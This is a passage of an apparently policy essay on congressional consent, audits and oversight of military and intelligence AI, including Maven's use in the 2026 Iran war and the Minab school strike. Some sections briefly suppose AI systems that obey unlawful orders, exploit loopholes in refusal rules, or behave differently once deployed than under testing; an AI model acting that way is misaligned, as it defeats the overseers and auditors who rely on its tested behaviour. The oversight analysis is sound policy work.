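Congress gets this advantage only if it first enacts the ban, which few presidents would willingly sign. A later Congress could also undo the ban by approving all military AI in one paragraph of a defence bill.

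### Software that can't refuse

O'Keefe justifies such a strong rule by pointing out that people in government can refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers and civil servants must obey the law and lack many of the president's legal protections, so they have good reason not to take part in abuses. Software has no conscience or fear of prison, and its builders could make it obey every order.

AI can weaken this check even if a person still approves each decision. If each member of a targeting cell had a 1% chance of refusing or reporting an unlawful order, and decided independently, someone in a cell of 2,000 people would almost certainly do so, but the chance would be only 18% in a cell of 20, about the number an Army corps needed with Maven. Real people influence each other, so these figures are only illustrative.

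Human refusal isn't reliable either. At My Lai in 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians. A few soldiers refused to shoot, and a helicopter crew rescued some villagers, but the killing went on for hours. O'Keefe accepts that individuals can be wicked but says one person can do only limited damage, whereas a single AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy.

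He therefore compares choosing a system to choosing a senior official. The Senate confirms only top officials because it has no time to vote on everyone. If one system did most of a department's work, its design would matter at least as much as who runs the department.

The comparison with Senate confirmation works well for judging character. Senators consider how a nominee has behaved, not just whether he meets a list of requirements, and they could judge a model the same way. They might even have better evidence about a model, because testers can give it 10,000 imaginary unlawful orders and count how often it obeys, which nobody can do with a nominee. Like some nominees, the model may behave differently once it is in service.

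The comparison with Senate confirmation is weaker after the vote. A defense secretary remains the same person, while a supplier may replace a model every two months. Congress can also question the secretary about his reasons and impeach him. The Constitution lets the Senate alone confirm him by a simple majority, but *Chadha* prevents Congress from giving the Senate the same power over software, so approving a chatbot could take more votes than confirming the secretary.

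Designers can choose whether an AI obeys unlawful orders, so Congress could also require government AI to refuse them. O'Keefe has argued for this too, but he expects clever systems to find loopholes. For example, an order to look for crimes only among the president's critics, using lawfully collected data, might not break any rule clear enough for the software to apply. That is a good reason to examine the whole system before prosecutors use it, but it doesn't show that Congress is the best body to do so.

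### Whether the argument works abroad

Most of O'Keefe's candidate uses are domestic: criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and the deployment of troops inside the United States. He prioritises uses that threaten the constitutional order and are hard to remedy. A president who used AI in these ways against his opponents might never face a fair election again, a danger that doesn't arise when a drone abroad mistakes lorries for missile launchers.

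Some of his reasoning does apply abroad. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders there too, and a mistaken strike is even harder to undo than a wrongful prosecution. The victims can't vote and can rarely sue in American courts. But delay is more dangerous when an enemy is shooting, and the president's constitutional powers as commander in chief are probably strongest on a battlefield.

The exemption for narrow AI would also have to change. O'Keefe includes it because such software is unlikely to displace enough civil servants to be destabilising. But software that only marks missile launchers is narrow and can still get people killed. For battlefield software, the exemption should depend on how much harm an error could do.

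For tools used abroad, requiring the consent of Congress makes the most sense when the tool could start a war. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, so Congress has a strong claim to decide whether software may attack a foreign country's computers without anyone ordering it to. Its claim is weaker for a tool like Maven when used in a war that Congress has already authorised.

Some intelligence work would be hard to classify as foreign or domestic. The NSA targets foreigners abroad, but some of them talk to Americans. If software ranks those calls, the agency could describe the work as foreign intelligence and a committee could describe it as domestic. Under a consent law, that classification would determine whether the NSA could use the software. Congress could settle this by having the law cover any tool that searches Americans' communications, wherever the other caller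 lives.

### A consent rule for autonomous weapons

Gillibrand's bill in the U.S. Senate would ban the Pentagon from developing, buying or using autonomous weapons without Congress's consent, except for a few kinds such as supervised defences against incoming missiles. The Pentagon would have to give Congress 30 days' notice before fielding one of the exempt kinds. For any other autonomous weapon, including the drone that hunts missile launchers, the defence secretary would need a joint resolution, which passes both chambers and goes to the president like a bill. Maven would need only approval inside the Pentagon and notice to Congress.

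| | O'Keefe's proposal | Gillibrand's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before approval | Allowed | Unclear, because the ban covers development |
| What Congress receives | Technical description, test results, planned limits | Need for the weapon, limits, legal opinion, safeguards, role of human judgment |
| Changes by Congress | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Senate vote | Usually 60 votes to end debate | Simple majority after at most 10 hours |
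| Duration | Congress may set a limit | Three years, renewable |

The fast vote would help in the Senate. In the House, the bill would move a resolution out of committee after 20 days but wouldn't guarantee a vote.

Because the ban covers development and the request doesn't have to include test results, Congress might have to approve the launcher drone before anyone had built one. Members wouldn't know whether it would attack three or 30 lorries in every 100 vehicles. O'Keefe's exemption for testing avoids this problem.

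The bill requires the resolution to name the weapon and its missions, but the text it prescribes for the resolution mentions only the date of the secretary's request. Members couldn't add the missing details because the bill bars amendments.

Gillibrand had no co-sponsors when she announced the bill, according to Defense One's *New bill aims to regulate military uses of AI* (2026). The Senate committee mostly followed the Coons-Reed bill instead, which leaves approval of autonomous weapons to the Pentagon.

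### The ban on nuclear launch by AI

A flat ban is the strictest consent rule, because it gives the executive no procedure for requesting an exception. The main example is the proposal to stop AI from deciding to launch nuclear weapons. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, which summarises the Michigan Democrat's March bill, argues that some command decisions are "too risky and too consequential for machines to decide", however good the machines are.

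The idea had support from both parties in 2023. Ted Lieu and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Ken Buck, a Republican, backed it in the House. LegiScan's page on the House bill (2023) lists 21 Democratic and five Republican sponsors. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* (2023) with two other Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent.

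Markey's bill would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon that launched a nuclear weapon, or selected targets for one, without "meaningful human control". It defined this as human control over selecting and attacking targets, and over when, where and how the weapon is used. The bill didn't cover software that recommends targets to a person. Neither version of the bill became law.

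The Senate committee's defence bill for fiscal 2027 revived the idea. It would prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", according to the Arms Control Association. For other lethal force, the draft requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports. Slotkin had expected her bill to go into the committee's base text, and told NOTUS that this was a sign of bipartisan agreement (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*). It isn't clear whether the ban survived in the text negotiators released on 8 December.

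Gillibrand's bill is broader than the Senate committee's ban because it would also stop AI from selecting nuclear targets. Suppose software ranks 500 missile silos and bases, a general accepts the first 100, and the president later orders the attack. The committee's ban allows this because people decided to launch. Whether Gillibrand's bill allows it depends on whether ranking counts as "selection". Her bill also lists nuclear targeting among the uses that senior officials may approve, although another section forbids it. *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026) calls the prohibition absolute, so she should delete that entry.

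Existing law is much weaker. In section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, Congress stated a policy that AI "should not compromise" nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, contains no prohibition, penalty or limit on spending. Congress also stated in the section that AI could strengthen the security of early warning networks.

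Early warning may be the bigger danger, and neither proposed ban would cover it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. If an AI system made the same mistake today and a president launched because of it, a person would still have made the decision. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review went further than the Senate's wording by promising human involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions, but a later administration can drop that promise without asking Congress.

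A flat ban on letting AI make launch decisions is still worth having. It fits in one sentence, reveals no secrets, applies to every new model and doesn't delay anything the Pentagon says it wants to do. Having Congress approve systems one at a time is much harder.

### Gridlock, secrecy and new models

Congress passed fewer than 300 laws in 2023 and 2024 together. If one in 20 of the AI uses that the Pentagon and the CIA have counted needed approval, Congress would have to pass about 34 more laws. It could put all the approvals into the yearly defence bill, which it reliably passes, but a member who objected to one system would then have to vote against more than $1 trillion of defence spending to oppose it.

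O'Keefe replies that early Congresses decided such details as the number of troops and their daily rations, and that automating the executive without much stronger oversight would be disastrous. But the need for oversight doesn't show that Congress can manage this kind, since the software may change every two months and rations didn't. Whether gridlock is acceptable depends on what happens in the meantime. People can keep doing prosecutors' work while Congress delays software for it, but soldiers may die if Congress delays software that stops missiles. That is a good reason to require consent only for a few uses that can wait.

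Secrecy is harder to deal with. If Congress passed a public law approving a drone that hunts mobile missile launchers, a rival would learn of the drone and could start hiding its launchers. Congress could put the details in a classified annex, as it does for intelligence budgets, but then many members might vote on something they hadn't read. The Washington Post later reported that before the 2002 vote on the Iraq war, no more than six senators read past the summary of the 92-page classified assessment of Iraq's weapons.

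Approvals under Gillibrand's proposal would last three years, like those in the Coons-Reed bill, so a supplier could replace a model many times before Congress voted again. To renew an approval, the secretary would have to send Congress a new full request, certify that the weapon had stayed within its approved limits and win another vote. O'Keefe would have each law granting approval list permitted changes, such as security fixes, and forbid riskier uses. A new model that does the same job falls between these categories. Congress could allow the replacement automatically if it passed the original tests with no more errors than the old model.

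Neither plan has an emergency procedure for approvals. If an enemy suddenly began using drone swarms that only an unapproved system could stop, the Pentagon would have to wait for a vote or break the law. Congress could let the president approve a system for 60 days, to cover the most urgent period, and require him to switch it off after that unless Congress had voted to allow it.

### Technical staff for Congress

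Members would also need to understand what they were approving. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress, says that legislators and their staff are not usually at the forefront of technology. Congress also has to write its own laws, whereas civil servants in parliamentary systems develop more of the policy.

Congress once had its own agency for assessing technology, the Office of Technology Assessment. It created the office in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995, after Republicans took control promising to cut spending. The office had about 140 permanent staff and produced roughly 750 reports. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter concluded that a near-perfect missile defence based in space was too unlikely to guide policy. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the paper, but the office had outside experts review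 it and stood by it.

That kind of independence would be valuable for AI, but many of the office's studies took more than a year, and a supplier might replace a model several times in that period. O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with its own specialists, security clearances and secure computers. Its staff would run some tests themselves and check the methods that agencies and outside groups use in theirs. Members of Congress could also try prototypes there, which might teach them more than a briefing.

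The new office would have separate staff for the majority and the minority, plus some shared nonpartisan staff. The majority would get more money, but the law would protect the minority's share. Each party would then have experts it trusted and a reason to keep the office open. But the two teams might interpret the same 3% error rate in opposite ways, leaving members to believe whichever answer they preferred. The shared staff should therefore run the tests and give the same results to all members with access, while the party teams advise on whether the risk is worth taking.

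Sixty specialists at $250,000 each, including overheads, would cost $15 million a year, about one dollar for every $76,000 in the negotiated defence bill. Congress could hire them without adopting a consent rule and have them start by reading the notices it already receives.

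## Audit by people outside the chain of command

Specialists on the congressional staff could explain a notice about an AI tool, but they would still depend on the agency's account of it. In an audit, someone outside the chain of command that runs the tool checks that account by examining whether people used the tool as approved and whether it works as claimed.

Testers check whether a tool works, and reviewers decide whether anyone may use it. Suppose testers find that 1% of a targeting tool's recommendations are wrong. Reviewers accept that rate and approve the tool for use if its images are less than 24 hours old and an officer spends at least two minutes on each target. Six months later an auditor samples the logs and finds week-old images, approvals after 15 seconds and an error rate of 3%. The tests and the review may both have been sound, but the headquarters isn't using the tool the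 way the reviewers approved.

The auditor could find this only because the approval contained numbers. If the approval had required only "appropriate levels of human judgment", the auditor would have had nothing to measure.

The CIA's interrogation programme shows what such a comparison can uncover. In 2002 the Justice Department approved waterboarding on the basis of a written description. Two years later the CIA's inspector general reported that interrogators had used far more water, and used the method far more often, than the description allowed.

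### How many cases to check

An auditor should pick cases at random from the logs, because a unit that chooses its own cases will tend to offer its best work. The auditor then compares each recommendation with what was really at the site. The evidence might include later images, reports from troops, hospital records and the work of journalists.

The number of cases an auditor needs to check depends on how rare the errors are. If a share *p* of recommendations is wrong and the auditor checks *n* of them, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the auditor needs to check roughly 3/*p* recommendations, which brings the chance of finding none down to 5%.

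*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the campaign in Iran at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The table uses this figure as a realistic total and assumes that software recommended all the strikes.

| Error rate | Wrong strikes among 13,000 | Cases to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 650 | 59 |
| 3% | 390 | 99 |
| 1% | 130 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 13 | 2,995 |

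An auditor who wants to detect a 1% error rate needs to check about 300 cases, whether the campaign involved 13,000 strikes or 130,000. If those 300 cases contain no errors, the auditor can conclude only that the rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for dozens of wrong strikes.

Finding one error also doesn't show whether a tool has become worse. To tell an approved error rate of 1% from an actual rate of 3%, the auditor could check 500 cases and raise the alarm at ten errors or more. At 1%, the sample should contain about five errors, and the chance of a false alarm is only 3%. At 3%, it should contain about 15, and the auditor would raise the alarm about 93% of the time. If each case took four hours to reconstruct, the audit would take 2,000 hours, or about a year's work for one person, which is a small effort for a system that helps to choose thousands of targets.

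A purely random sample can miss the cases that matter most. If 130 of the 13,000 strikes were close to schools or hospitals, a sample of 500 would include about five of them. The auditor should check all 130 and sample the rest.

Missing ground truth is the larger problem. Suppose investigators can't establish what was at 100 of the 500 sites, and find 12 errors among the other 400. The overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.4%, if every unknown case was correct, to 22.4%, if every one was wrong. An honest auditor has to report both figures, and a committee could do little with a range that wide.

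### Overruling, missing systems and unread calls

Auditors should also measure how often operators overrule the software, but that rate means little by itself. If officers reject two recommendations in 1,000, the tool may be excellent, or the officers may be approving its recommendations with little scrutiny. Auditors also need to know how many of the recommendations were wrong and how many of those the officers rejected. If 30 of the 1,000 were wrong and officers stopped two of them, human approval provided very little protection.

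In training, an auditor can measure how often reviewers catch errors by adding known errors to the target list, much as airport managers test screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. Nobody could safely do that during real strikes. It would be safer with software that ranks intercepted calls, since a fake call would only waste an analyst's time.

An auditor must also check that every system in use appears in the records, because random sampling of logs can't find a system that has none. One method is to compare two independent lists. Suppose an agency's inventory has 40 AI systems, its payment records show 50, and 30 appear on both. The inventory contains 30 of the 50 systems in the payment records, or 60%. If it is equally complete for other systems, its 40 systems are 60% of a true total of about 67. The two lists together show 60 systems, so about seven are on neither.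 This is probably an underestimate, since an office that hides a system from one list may well hide it from the other.

The Pentagon's own officials suspect gaps of this size. The Washington Times (2026), writing about a GAO report, says the office of the under secretary for research estimates that it knows about only 70% to 80% of what the services are developing in fields including AI. An auditor who chose projects from that office's list would be unable to select a fifth or more of the work.

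Some intelligence errors are too rare to find efficiently by random sampling. If analysts review only the top 1,000 of a million ranked calls and ten important ones are among the rest, an auditor would have to listen to roughly 260,000 of the remaining calls for a 95% chance of finding even one. Targeted checks make more sense. After an attack, the auditor can look up calls by the people involved and see where the software ranked them. The auditor can also sample the calls just below the cut-off, where near misses are most likely. Neither method gives an overall error rate, but both can show a pattern, such as low rankings for a particular dialect.

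### The inspectors general

Inspectors general are watchdogs inside federal agencies who report to both the agency's head and Congress. The Pentagon, the CIA, the NSA and the NGA each have one, and another covers the intelligence agencies as a whole. The law gives them access to the people and materials they judge necessary for their work. But the defense secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from examining intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, and the CIA's director has a similar power. Both must explain such a decision to Congress, so there should at least be a record of any refusal.

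The most relevant audit so far is secret. In February 2026, weeks before the war with Iran began, the Pentagon's inspector general finished an evaluation of how the NGA had integrated Maven. The public entry for the report, *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven*, discloses only that it made one recommendation, which is still open. The inspector general's office says it has released no redacted version. A legislator with the right clearance should ask whether the evaluators sampled any detections and, if so, how many were wrong, because they may have examined only staffing and plans.

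The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's (OIG) public work on AI is mostly about plans. Its 2024 evaluation of how the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) governs and buys AI was meant to cover the products CDAO was acquiring. OIG dropped that part after finding that the basic policies were late. A charter setting out CDAO's role had been due in June 2022 and was still a draft two years later. GAO (2022) had reported the same weakness more than two years before OIG did, finding that the Pentagon hadn't clearly defined who was responsible for what. Neither finding shows whether any of the products worked.

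The Department of War inspector general's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), announced in June, covers open recommendations from the Maven evaluation and from a classified 2023 evaluation of language software at the Pentagon's intelligence agencies. Some of those recommendations had therefore been open for almost three years.

Defense Daily's *DoD and NSA Inspectors General to Evaluate NSA Use of AI/ML* reports that the two inspectors general also planned to compare the NSA's use of AI in its intercept work with Pentagon and intelligence guidance. This is a true audit, but its value depends on the guidance. If the guidance sets no maximum error rate, the NSA could follow it perfectly and still miss many urgent calls.

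The most useful public audit is about civilian harm rather than AI. In May 2026, Department of War OIG (2026) examined the Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce harm to civilians, which grouped 133 actions under 11 objectives. In February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the others. By September 2025, when the plan was due to finish, the department had fully met none of them, because officials had proposed abolishing much of the programme and offices stopped work without waiting for the secretary's decision.

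The losses included a shared database for recording civilian harm. It was due to start operating on 1 October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it. An auditor of Maven would have wanted this data as ground truth. According to The Intercept (2026), the commander of the war in Iran said on the day the evaluation came out that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. If that is right, an auditor could have perfect logs from Maven and still be unable to calculate its error rate.

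The evaluation also found that the Joint Staff's work on standard terms for degrees of certainty might fall short of what the plan intended. Standard terms matter because an auditor can't compare two headquarters if "probable" means 60% in one and 90% in the other. The Department of Defense OIG's *Management Advisory*, a related report on targeting terms, is classified.

The evaluators couldn't open the software that tracked progress on the plan. Policy officials told them that opening it would be pointless because offices had entered their progress incorrectly. The under secretary for policy then declined to produce a plan for complying with the law, so the main recommendation remains unresolved. An inspector general can report this publicly but can't order him to act.

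President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025. The law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals had broken this law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors. Just Security reports that replacing Storch took nearly a year, and that his successor's actions and earlier ties to the administration have raised doubts about the office's independence.

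The evidence so far is mixed. The office still published a report saying that the Pentagon might be failing to comply with a policy required by federal law. But a former head of harm assessments at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre told The Intercept that the report was a "whitewash" that played down how far the department had dismantled its civilian protection work. The bigger effect of the dismissals may be that some audits never start, and there is no public record of those.

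### The Government Accountability Office

GAO works for Congress, so the defense secretary can't stop it from starting an audit. Under *31 U.S.C. 716*, agencies must give GAO the information it requires. If an agency delays, GAO can send a written request, and the agency's head has 20 days to respond. GAO can then sue, but not for records of activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence.

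GAO has broad access to ordinary Pentagon programmes. Its access to the intelligence agencies is much weaker, partly by habit. In 2001 GAO told Congress that it had broad authority to evaluate agencies' programmes but hadn't actively audited the CIA since the early 1960s. In 2006 it said it would keep its policy of avoiding intelligence work unless one of the intelligence committees asked for it, the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time.

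Congress tried to settle the dispute in 2010 by telling the director of national intelligence to write the rules. ODNI's *Comptroller General Access to Intelligence Community Information* (2011) tells agencies to cooperate "to the fullest extent possible" and forbids them to refuse all requests automatically. But it generally rules out audits of "core" work, which includes collection, analysis and "analytical techniques". It also bars agencies from sharing any information about sources and methods or covert action. McClanahan (2024), a national security lawyer, told a House subcommittee that this was a "severely restrictive" reading of GAO's authority.

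GAO could probably examine how the CIA trains staff to use a chatbot. It probably couldn't examine the software that ranks the NSA's intercepts, because the agency could call that an analytical technique. Maven may have become easier to audit when it moved from the NGA to the Pentagon's AI office in March 2026, because the directive applies only to intelligence agencies. The intelligence committees could also ask GAO to examine a particular tool and insist that the agency cooperate.

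GAO's recent findings are about how the Pentagon counts and buys AI. In October, it found that the department had no firm total of its AI uses. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three other agencies. Some officials told the auditors that they had trouble getting technical experts to judge contractors' proposals and found the costs hard to understand. A buyer who can't judge a proposal is unlikely to notice that a supplier's accuracy figure came from easy test images. None of GAO's public findings gives an error rate for a tool that recommends targets.

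GAO is also about to get a new head. The comptroller general serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. On 16 November Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official in the White House budget office (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*). The budget office has fought with GAO since Trump's first term. In September GAO ruled that Trump's cancellation of $810 million in spending was illegal, and the budget director called GAO "hyper partisan". The administration argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because it belongs to the legislative branch.

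A Senate committee approved Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO on a party-line vote on 1 December (Bracken, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, 2026). The full Senate may vote before the end of the year (Government Executive, *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Two Republican senators have expressed doubts, and Democrats object that the Senate skipped the bipartisan commission that is supposed to suggest candidates. Ueland might be independent, since a president can't fire him once he has the job. But if he won't press the Pentagon for records, Congress could have a weak auditor until about 2041.

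### The privacy board

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews counter-terrorism programmes for their effects on privacy and civil liberties. It belongs to the executive branch but is meant to be independent, and its members are allowed to see classified material. Former member Travis LeBlanc told Hendrix that the board has five seats and needs three members to conduct business.

In January 2025 Trump removed the three Democrats on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), leaving it with one member. One of those removed, Ed Felten, was a computer scientist, a rare background among intelligence overseers. PCLOB's September 2025 *Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which concerned the board's own software, noted that the board lacked a quorum.

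The staff still publish reports, under rules that the full board adopted in October 2024. In April 2026 they examined Section 702, the law that lets the government collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. They found agencies followed the targeting rules more than 99.8% of the time, according to MLex's *PCLOB says FISA reforms creating positive privacy, civil liberties effects* (2026). Senator Wyden dismissed the report as the work of a Trump appointee, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

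Wyden's objection doesn't show that the figure is wrong, but outsiders can't easily check it. If exactly 0.2% of targeting decisions broke the rules, an auditor would have to examine about 1,500 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. The compliance rate also doesn't measure whether software picks useful targets, because an analyst can follow every rule and still put the wrong foreigner under surveillance.

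Before the dismissals, the board had begun to look at programmes involving AI, including facial recognition at airports. Deeks suggests an expert board for national security AI, possibly with the same structure. Patel agrees that this kind of body is critical, but says the existing board would need a much wider mission and more resources. Its members would also need protection from dismissal, since a president who can remove three of them in a week can stop the board from functioning without abolishing it.

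### Overseers abroad

Several democracies have permanent expert bodies that watch their intelligence agencies. These bodies have more regular access than GAO does, but most have little authority over combat.

| Body | Main job | What it may see | Does it cover the armed forces? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: Investigatory Powers Commission (TIB) | Approves or blocks the use of intrusive powers in advance | The minister's authorisation and the case for it | Only military intelligence |
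| Netherlands: Review Committee on the Intelligence and Security Services (CTIVD) | Investigates whether the services obeyed the law | The services' files and computer systems | Only military intelligence |
| Britain: Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Judges approve warrants, and inspectors check how agencies use them | Records of surveillance and the data it produces | When they use surveillance powers |
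| Britain: Intelligence and Security Committee | Members of Parliament examine policy, spending and some operations | Secret material, unless ministers withhold it | Defence intelligence, but not combat |
| Canada: National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | Reviews any national security or intelligence activity of the government | Everything except cabinet secrets | Yes, for those activities |

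The Dutch system separates approval from audit. If the minister authorises the military intelligence service to hack a foreign server, the TIB makes a binding decision on whether the hack is lawful before it begins. The CTIVD can later inspect the service's computers to see what the hackers did. In 2022 it published a review of tools that automatically search enormous collections of public and purchased data, and concluded that the law's safeguards weren't adequate for such powerful tools. A body that approves one request at a time could easily miss such a problem.

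Advance approval works poorly for fast cyber operations, because hackers may need to move to a new server within hours. A temporary Dutch law that took effect in 2024 therefore shifted some of the checks from the TIB to the CTIVD. Unlike any of the American auditors, the CTIVD can order the services to stop an operation in progress. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 in protest at the planned change. The change does suit software that keeps altering its behaviour, as long as the CTIVD has enough engineers to follow it.

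In 2020, the newspaper NRC revealed that a Dutch army unit had been gathering data on people in the Netherlands during the pandemic. The unit didn't belong to either Dutch intelligence service, so the two oversight bodies didn't routinely review its work. They probably wouldn't routinely review a target-ranking tool at an army headquarters either.

In Britain, judges had approved MI5's warrants on the understanding that the agency handled intercepted material as the law required. In 2019 it emerged that MI5 had known for years of serious problems in one of its computer systems, including poor control over copying and deletion, and had been slow to tell the commissioner. A tribunal later ruled that MI5 had acted unlawfully. The judges had reviewed each request carefully, but they relied on a false description of how MI5 handled the data afterwards. The commissioner also has a panel of scientists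 whose advice on technology would help with an audit of AI.

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee explained in a 2015 report how GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, uses computers to filter intercepted communications so that analysts read only a tiny share of them. But when the committee investigated a 2015 drone strike in Syria that killed a British member of Islamic State, it could examine the intelligence about him but not the military operation, and the government refused to show it key papers that had gone to ministers. In May 2025 it complained publicly that it had too few staff and that they belonged to the Cabinet Office, part of which the committee oversees.

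British auditors would also struggle to find reliable information about civilian harm. A Ministry of Defence review found that adequate systems for tracking and investigating it either didn't exist, had fallen out of use or wouldn't suit a modern war, according to Ceasefire's *UK MoD review recommends strengthening procedures on civilian harm mitigation and response*.

Canada's review agency may be the best model for the United States, because it can follow a subject from one department to another. It could compare a spy agency's use of a language model with the army's, which would take several American inspectors general. When it reviewed how the border agency uses passenger data, partly through automated rules, to pick out travellers for closer examination, it found that the border agency hadn't documented its choices well enough for anyone to verify that they all complied with the law.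 The review agency has since begun a wider study of AI in national security. Its recommendations aren't binding, though, and it could review a strike by Canadian aircraft only as far as intelligence was involved.

### Late, short of engineers and easy to remove

Audits are often too slow to prevent the next mistake. The Pentagon's inspector general started the civilian harm evaluation at the end of 2024 and published it about 17 months later. In that time, a supplier that releases a model every two months would have released eight new ones.

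Auditors could instead check 42 cases a month throughout the year. That is about 500 a year, or 84 for each version of a model if versions are replaced every two months. With 84 cases, they would have a 97% chance of finding at least one error in a version that was wrong 4% of the time, but only a 57% chance if it was wrong 1% of the time. Continuous checks would therefore catch a bad update fairly quickly but need the full year to detect a small decline. Inspectors general can also report a serious problem before an audit is finished by sending the agency's head an urgent letter, which the head must pass to Congress within seven days.

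Auditors, like testers, can measure a model's error rate without understanding the model, so the shortage of technical staff matters less than it might seem. For the flour warehouse, the audit team would need a statistician to draw the sample and an image analyst to identify the flour. Finding out why the model labelled the flour as rockets is harder. The team would need engineers, and permission to rerun the supplier's model on the same picture. The Pentagon could write that permission into its contracts.

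Agencies can also refuse to hand over records. An auditor can discourage this by reporting the error rate as a range, with every withheld case counted as an error at the upper end. If an agency withholds 20 cases out of 500 and the auditor finds five errors in the rest, the auditor would publish a range of 1% to 5%. An agency with a good tool would then have a reason to produce the missing files.

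No accounting rule can protect an auditor from dismissal, but Congress could divide the audit between two offices with different weaknesses. A president can fire an inspector general, who can see the NSA's ranking software, but not the comptroller general, whose staff at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) mostly can't see it. Congress could have GAO draw the random case numbers and publish the number of cases, while the inspector general's cleared staff retrieve the files and judge them. A new inspector general who wanted to abandon the audit would then have to explain to GAO what had happened to the remaining cases.

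## The 2026 Iran war as a test

Auditors haven't published an error rate for Maven, but its use against Iran shows what leaders can learn without one. The United States and Israel began the war on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help within 24 hours. On the first morning, missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The evidence strongly suggests the missiles were American, but the Pentagon still hasn't published the findings of its inquiry.

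### What AI did in the campaign

Officials have confirmed on the record that Maven played a large part. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for the Middle East, said in March that his staff were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Hudson reports in Foreign Policy in Focus that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes.

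AI's effect on speed is less certain. Wilbanks and Chappell's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) says the first day's total was reportedly ten times what staff could process before Maven. It also cites Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, which counted 17,000 American and Israeli targets in 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented". But it cautions that nobody can say definitively that AI made this pace possible. The United States also had plenty of aircraft and missiles, and years to prepare a target list.

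Accounts of Claude's role conflict. Earlier reports, summarised by The Decoder, said that Claude was embedded in Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. A source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic’s battle with the Pentagon* that the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that Claude did not draw up target lists. Both accounts come from unnamed officials or people with an interest in the answer, and the Pentagon has published nothing that would settle the matter.

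The evidence is better for Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In June the Pentagon's AI chief said in a sworn court filing that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows used to send "over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours". But the statement leaves out what Grok did. It may have ranked the targets or summarised reports about them.

### The strike on the school

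The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building once belonged to the base, but the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than a decade before the war, according to an Associated Press (AP) investigation, *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On the morning of the strike, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to collect their children, but some parents were still on their way when the missiles struck.

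Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them pupils. Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, and thinks the total could be as high as 168.

Open sources provide good evidence that the United States fired the missile. The investigative group Bellingcat authenticated a video of a Tomahawk striking next to the school, and the United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks, ProPublica reports. But the administration hasn't formally accepted responsibility. President Trump said on 7 March that Iran had done it. In June he said "Mistakes are made", but late that month he also told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

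Almost everything known about the cause comes from anonymous officials. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that military investigators had preliminarily found the United States responsible and suspected outdated targeting data. The coordinates came from a database kept by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that still listed the school as part of the base. An official told AP that one analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it.

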